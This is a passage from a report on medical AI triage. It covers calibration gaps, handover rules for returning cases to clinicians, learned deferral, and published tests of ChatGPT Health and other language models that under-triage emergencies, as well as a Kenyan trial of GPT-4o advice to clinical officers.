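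### What reporting standards and regulators require

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, recommends reporting both calibration and discrimination, as well as results for important groups of patients. It doesn't set an acceptable level of error or include a separate item for programs that choose when to stop asking questions. CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials, and DECIDE-AI, for early use in clinics, concentrate on how people used the system and what errors occurred, so a study can follow either guideline without publishing a calibration curve.

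Regulators leave similar gaps. Under the EU's AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, once those rules apply. The Act also requires human oversight but sets no limit on calibration error. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked makers of AI-enabled devices to report results with confidence intervals and by patient group, but it did not set a required level of calibration either. A developer whose program sends patients home when their estimated risk is below 4.8% therefore has no official figure for how far from 4.8% the real risk may be.

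## Rules for returning a case to a human clinician

A program can use its own probabilities to decide when to pass a patient to a clinician, but those probabilities may be wrong. Designers can therefore combine several handover rules, including some that don't depend on the probabilities.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Does it depend on calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A danger sign, such as fainting with chest pain | Recognisable emergencies, including diseases the program doesn't list | Emergencies without the sign, or with a sign nobody asked about | No |
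| A severe disease above its cost-based threshold | Dangerous diseases that are unlikely but still worth checking | Patients whose risk the program understates | Yes, at low probabilities |
| No diagnosis at the commit threshold | Cases the program finds ambiguous | Confident mistakes | Yes, at high probabilities |
| A case outside the program's scope | Patients unlike those in its trials | Unlisted diseases that look like listed ones | No, if the limit is a plain fact such as age |
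| Contradictory or unreliable answers | Confusion and misheard replies | Omitted facts, and false answers that agree with each other | No, if the check compares answers directly |
| The patient's request | Worries that no question covered | Patients who don't realise they are in danger | No |

A danger-sign rule sends the patient to urgent care as soon as the sign appears, even if the program gives every dangerous disease a low probability. A rule about vomiting blood would have sent the submarine patient with the bleeding ulcer ashore even without a diagnosis.

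A rule that returns a case when a patient has a danger sign works only if the program can recognise the sign. In the opinion article *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) argues that AI can be good at finding people at risk of a heart attack and still fail a woman who says only that she feels "just off". The program also has to ask every patient about danger signs, and an interview as short as CaRDI's leaves little room for those questions unless the designer makes them compulsory.

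Abstaining below a commit threshold helps only if the program assigns low confidence to the cases it gets wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots judged how urgently psychiatric patients needed care and rated their own confidence. They reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated, so a rule that escalated low-confidence answers would have caught none of those emergencies.

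Developers can also train a model to judge when it has enough evidence, instead of fixing a threshold. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small language model to follow a conversation between clinicians and a patient and repeatedly choose between naming a diagnosis and waiting for more conversation. The training penalised a wrong first diagnosis more heavily than never giving one. The model's first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of 60 simulated emergency calls. Ge and colleagues call waiting "deferral", but the model does not hand the case to anybody, so a clinic would still need a rule for cases that remain unclear when the conversation ends.

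A program can detect unreliable answers by asking about an important fact twice in different words. If a patient denies pain on exertion but says that climbing stairs brings it on, the program should ask again and, if the conflict remains, pass the case to a clinician. MoBayes gives doubtful answers less weight, but this seldom made it abstain when the simulated patient was confused.

### When a stated risk of 2.5% is really 6%

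In the chest-pain example, the program estimates a 2.5% coronary risk for each of the 800 patients without pain on exertion. The loss is set at 100 for a missed coronary case and 5 for a needless emergency visit. The program sends all 800 patients home because the expected loss per patient is 2.5 for sending them home and 4.9 for emergency care.

If the real risk is 6%, sending a patient home has an expected loss of 100 × 0.06 = 6.0, and emergency care has an expected loss of 5 × 0.94 = 4.7. The program still sends the patient home because it calculates a risk of 2.5%. Of the 800 patients, 48 have acute coronary syndrome instead of the predicted 20.

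Suppose there is also a fixed rule that anyone who is sweating and whose pain spreads to the arm goes to emergency care. Half of the coronary patients and 5% of the others have both symptoms, which the program did not use in calculating its 2.5%. The table compares this rule with one based on tiredness, a much vaguer sign that half of the coronary patients and 40% of the others report. All the figures are invented.

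| Rule for the 800 patients | Coronary cases sent home (risk 2.5%) | Needless referrals (risk 2.5%) | Loss per patient (risk 2.5%) | Coronary cases sent home (risk 6%) | Needless referrals (risk 6%) | Loss per patient (risk 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger-sign rule | 20 | 0 | 2.5 | 48 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Refer for sweating and arm pain | 10 | 39 | 1.5 | 24 | 38 | 3.2 |
| Refer for tiredness | 10 | 312 | 3.2 | 24 | 301 | 4.9 |
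| Refer everybody | 0 | 780 | 4.9 | 0 | 752 | 4.7 |

The rule for sweating and arm pain catches half of the coronary cases whether or not the stated risk is right, because it doesn't use that number. It also produces about 39 needless referrals, which is acceptable because patients with these symptoms have a coronary risk of about 20%, even if the program's 2.5% is right for the group as a whole. A well-calibrated program that asked about these symptoms would refer the same people.

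The rule for tiredness also reduces the loss if the program understates the risk. But if the program estimates the risk correctly, the rule sends 312 people to hospital unnecessarily and makes the average result worse than no rule would. If a designer keeps adding vague danger signs, the program will eventually refer nearly everybody.

The clinic could instead lower the referral threshold from 4.8% to 2.0%, in case real risks are 2.4 times the stated ones. In this example, the program would then refer all 800 patients, because it gives each a risk of 2.5%. The danger-sign rule adds information that distinguishes between these patients, but it misses the 24 coronary patients who lack the sign.

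### Learning who will do better

A program may be unsure about a case that a clinician would find just as hard. Escalating it takes up the clinician's time without improving the decision. Learned deferral tries to avoid this by training a second model on past cases for which researchers know the system's answer, a clinician's answer and the truth. For each new case, the second model predicts how well each would do, and escalates if:

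system's expected loss > clinician's expected loss + cost of the clinician's time

Suppose the system's expected loss is 3.0 for each of two patients, and using the clinician's time adds 0.5 to the loss. If the clinician's expected loss for the first patient is 2.0, the total is 2.5 and the case should go to the clinician. If it is 2.8 for the second, the total is 3.3 and the system should keep the case. A commit threshold would give the same decision for both patients, because it depends only on the system's confidence.

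Learned deferral can work even when the diagnostic system's probabilities are badly calibrated. For example, the deferral model might learn that when the system gives an older woman a 2% probability of a disease, her actual risk is usually 6%, and refer such patients to a clinician. But the deferral model's predictions have to be right, and they can become outdated when the clinic changes its staff or language model.

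An early medical version chose antibiotics. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) treats deferral as one more option beside the drugs:

r(defer) = r(a) + λ

Here r is the reward for a good result, a is the treatment the doctor chose, and λ is a bonus for leaving the decision to the doctor. With a bonus of 0.1, the model should choose a drug itself only if its expected reward is more than 0.1 higher than the doctor's. Once the model left more than 40% of cases to doctors, its advantage over them on the remaining cases grew, because it learned to act where doctors did worst.

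CoDoC applies the same idea to medical images. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it uses the confidence score of an existing image-reading model to decide whether to accept the model's reading or send the image to a clinician. In tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis, it produced fewer false alarms than clinicians working alone, and clinicians had to read fewer images.

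Researchers have often simulated the human decisions in these comparisons. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) instead used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, covering 14 possible findings. They also added a third option, in which the radiologist sees the AI's output before deciding.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
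| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who always see the AI's output | 92.3% |
| Learned choice between AI and radiologist | 92.0% |
| Learned choice between AI, radiologist, and radiologist with AI | 97.5% |

Ordinary learned deferral was no better than the AI alone. The version with three options was much more accurate and sent 38% of decisions to a human. This suggests that showing a clinician the AI's answer helps with some findings and does harm with others, so the choice of when to show it is important.

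The test has important limits. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled the readings and treated them as one person's, whereas a real case goes to a particular radiologist. A version given only the name of the finding, without the image, did as well as any other. The method may therefore have learned which findings suit which reader, and little about individual patients. Ordinary deferral did beat both the AI and the radiologists on two larger collections of X-rays, but the researchers had simulated the AI's readings there.

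X-rays also differ from interviews in that the AI and the radiologist see the same evidence. A clinician who takes over an interview can ask new questions, and past records don't show how the patient would have answered them.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage, or how it judges the urgency of a patient's need for care. They wrote 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

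In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the system recommended waiting up to 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended a doctor's visit in 64.8% of responses where the patient could have stayed at home, but it sent none of these patients to the emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses came from only four descriptions of two illnesses. Of the 33 errors, 28 were for a severe asthma attack and five were for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. The 51.6% error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

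In the asthma cases it got wrong, ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A fixed danger-sign rule would not let other findings cancel the warning.

Reassurance from friends or relatives also affected the advice in borderline cases, where the recommended urgency changed in 13.3% of responses with reassurance and 3.3% without it. About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

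ChatGPT Health can also display a banner with a crisis line when a user may be suicidal. The banner appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. In one case, the patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that added normal results, although normal results do not make the patient safer. A safeguard has to respond to the danger sign itself, whatever else the patient mentions.

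OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, Pulse Today reports. According to NEWSru.co.il's *ChatGPT Health занижает серьезность примерно половины экстренных медицинских случаев*, the company said the product is meant to ask clarifying questions. The researchers had told it to choose an answer without asking any.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 descriptions to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the wording and the form of the answer. They did not test ChatGPT Health. The table shows how often the models recommended too little urgency for the same four emergency descriptions.

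| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters only | 20.8% |

Every free-text error was a recommendation to see somebody the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many were conditional, such as advice to check blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high. The physician who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed to go to an emergency department.

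This critique weakens the headline figure but does not show that the advice is safe. In every format the researchers used, the models often recommended less than emergency care when the asthma case had no test results. Conditional advice also leaves the patient to recognise the danger and act on it. Neither study let a model ask a question and receive an answer, so neither measured how well an interviewing system would escalate. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test with several turns and scripted replies.

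Hedged advice can also mislead the reader about how urgent a case is. In a related study of smaller models, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), two language models classified one reply to the asthma case as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician found no definite recommendation in the same reply and thought the patient needed an urgent one.

Later models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on questions about breathing and the lungs, 50 of them high-risk. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency for four of these 50, Gemini 3.5 Flash for eight and Grok 4.1 for 11. Newer models did better on MedSafe-Dx, but that benchmark used different patients.

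### Patients who omit symptoms or stay at home

Escalation is harder with real patients than in these written cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which users reported too few of their symptoms and misapplied even correct advice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers real-world triage the decisive test for such systems and thinks human clinicians currently do it better.

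In the chest-pain example, 80 of every 100 coronary patients have pain on exertion. Suppose one in ten of those 80 doesn't mention it, and one in five of the people told to go to hospital stays at home. Only about 58 of the 100 then reach emergency care, although the program followed its rule every time.

Some evidence suggests, however, that patients don't always ignore a program's advice. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of patients' plans and actual care after they used an AI symptom checker. The assessment reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. A clinic should still check whether referred patients arrive.

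### Whether the clinician makes the decision safer

A clinician who receives a case may accept a wrong suggestion or reject a right one. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, describes both problems in systems that give doctors a second opinion. In a trial with actors, physicians' edits made AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better.

Adding a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A physician corrects five of its ten mistakes but changes six of its right answers to wrong ones. Together they are right in 89 cases, one fewer than the AI alone. As the AI becomes more accurate, the physician has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that they could change to wrong ones.

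The largest direct test in this report of clinicians working with a language model took place in Kenya, where Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half of those in the trial used an electronic record in which OpenAI's GPT-4o automatically checked their notes and suggested changes, and the rest used the same record without GPT-4o. The officers made every decision, so the trial tested AI advice to clinicians, not an AI that interviews patients and hands some of them over.

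| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |
| Median consultation time | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

Expert reviewers examined 2,000 of the consultations. The odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

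One reason may be that officers often did not follow the advice. The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts, the system's most serious warnings, and considered 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed only 195 in full and 573 in part. The reviewers judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of those (716 minus 195) the officer had not fully followed the advice. Officers ignoring good advice was probably a bigger problem in this trial than their following advice that was wrong.

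The outcome measure may also have missed some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect. Missing such a defect might not cause treatment to fail within 14 days. Many common infections also clear up even when the first treatment was poorly chosen.

Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the AI had caused harm, but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Measuring modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice, though this would not help if officers ignored it.

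Each escalation also takes a clinician's time. If six independent triggers each stop 5% of cases, together they stop about 26%. For 1,000 patients, that means 265 extra consultations, or nearly 49 hours at 11 minutes each. If most of those cases are harmless, clinicians may start to skim the notes. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* warns that clinicians in busy settings are already overloaded and often reluctant to spend time on AI systems.

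AI can reduce workload when the task is narrow. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a Swedish trial assigned about 90% of breast scans to a single radiologist with AI and cut reading work by 44.3%. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Clinicians would find it harder to review an interview this quickly, because they may need to question the patient again.

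### Who should decide on treatment

People disagree about whether a clinician must approve treatment even where an AI is more accurate. Utah's medical licensing board took the stricter view when it objected to automatic prescription renewals. Requiring approval lets a clinician notice facts that never reached the software, and gives patients somebody to hold responsible. It may also preserve clinicians' skills, which Agweyu and colleagues warn could decline if clinicians rely on automated reasoning. An error in widely used software can also affect thousands of patients before anyone notices it, more than one doctor's bad habit would.

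The argument against requiring a doctor's approval in every case is that patients may get worse or later decisions. If doctors who override an AI usually make the treatment worse, the requirement protects accountability but harms patients' health. There may also be no doctor available to give approval. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries. A patient in sub-Saharan Africa may therefore have to choose between software and no prompt advice.

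Patients differ in how much they mind each possible harm, so a more accurate diagnosis does not settle which option is best. The patient has to weigh the harms, whether a clinician or a program explains the options.

No trial has yet shown that treatments chosen by MIRA or AMIE help patients, so the evidence does not support letting AI make treatment decisions in general. The case for less supervision is stronger for narrow tasks such as UpDoc's insulin adjustments. A trial of any particular task could compare the AI's decisions with and without a clinician's approval, and measure both patients' outcomes and how often the clinician agrees.

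### A handover specification

An escalation rule has to specify how soon to refer the case, to whom, and what happens if nobody responds. The times in this example are illustrative, and each clinic would have to set its own.

| Trigger | Urgency | Recipient | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger sign | Immediate, and the interview stops | Ambulance or emergency department | Clinic staff phone the patient within 5 minutes and call an ambulance if they can't confirm that help is coming |
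| Acute coronary syndrome above 4.8% | Immediate | Emergency department | Same as for a danger sign |
| No diagnosis at the commit threshold | Within 24 hours | Primary care clinician | The system books the next urgent appointment and tells the patient which symptoms need emergency care |
| Outside the program's scope | Same day for new symptoms | A clinician who treats that group, such as a midwife | The on-call doctor takes the case after 2 hours |
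| Contradictory answers | Within 1 hour if they concern a danger sign | Nurse, who repeats the questions by phone | The system assumes the more dangerous answer is true |
| Patient's request | Same day, or sooner if the patient is worried about an emergency | Nurse or clinician | The patient gets a staffed phone number and an urgent appointment |

For the two immediate triggers, the program should, without waiting for a clinician to approve the message, tell the patient to seek help. For the other triggers, the case should stay open until a named person accepts it, and the program should record when they do.

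The handover note should give the clinician enough information to disagree with the program. It should begin with what triggered the handover, the required urgency in fixed terms, and the patient's location and phone number. It should then give the patient's own words, any measurements, and every danger-sign question, marked "yes", "no", "unsure" or "not asked". The probabilities and suggested diagnoses, with the threshold that applied, should come last so that the clinician can form an opinion before seeing them. The note should also include what the program has already told the patient.

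The clinic must also audit cases the program did not escalate, because most missed emergencies won't show up in complaints or in reviews of escalated cases. Staff can't recover missing answers from transcripts, so they have to follow up with these patients, as they would in silent running.

With the rule for sweating and arm pain in place, the program sends home about 740 of the 800 chest-pain patients. If its 2.5% is right, about 10 of them have acute coronary syndrome, and if the real risk is 6%, about 24 do. A 10% sample, the upper end of Utah's plan for later renewals, would contain on average one such patient if the risk is 2.5% and two or three if it is 6%. Finding two would be weak evidence that the program is wrong, because a correct program would produce two or more in the sample about a quarter of the time. If the real risk is 6%, following up all 740 would reveal about 24 cases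 instead of the predicted 10, far more than chance could plausibly explain. A new program therefore needs follow-up of every patient it sends home until the clinic has counted enough outcomes to trust its low probabilities. After that the clinic can move to random samples, and return to full follow-up whenever the supplier changes the model.
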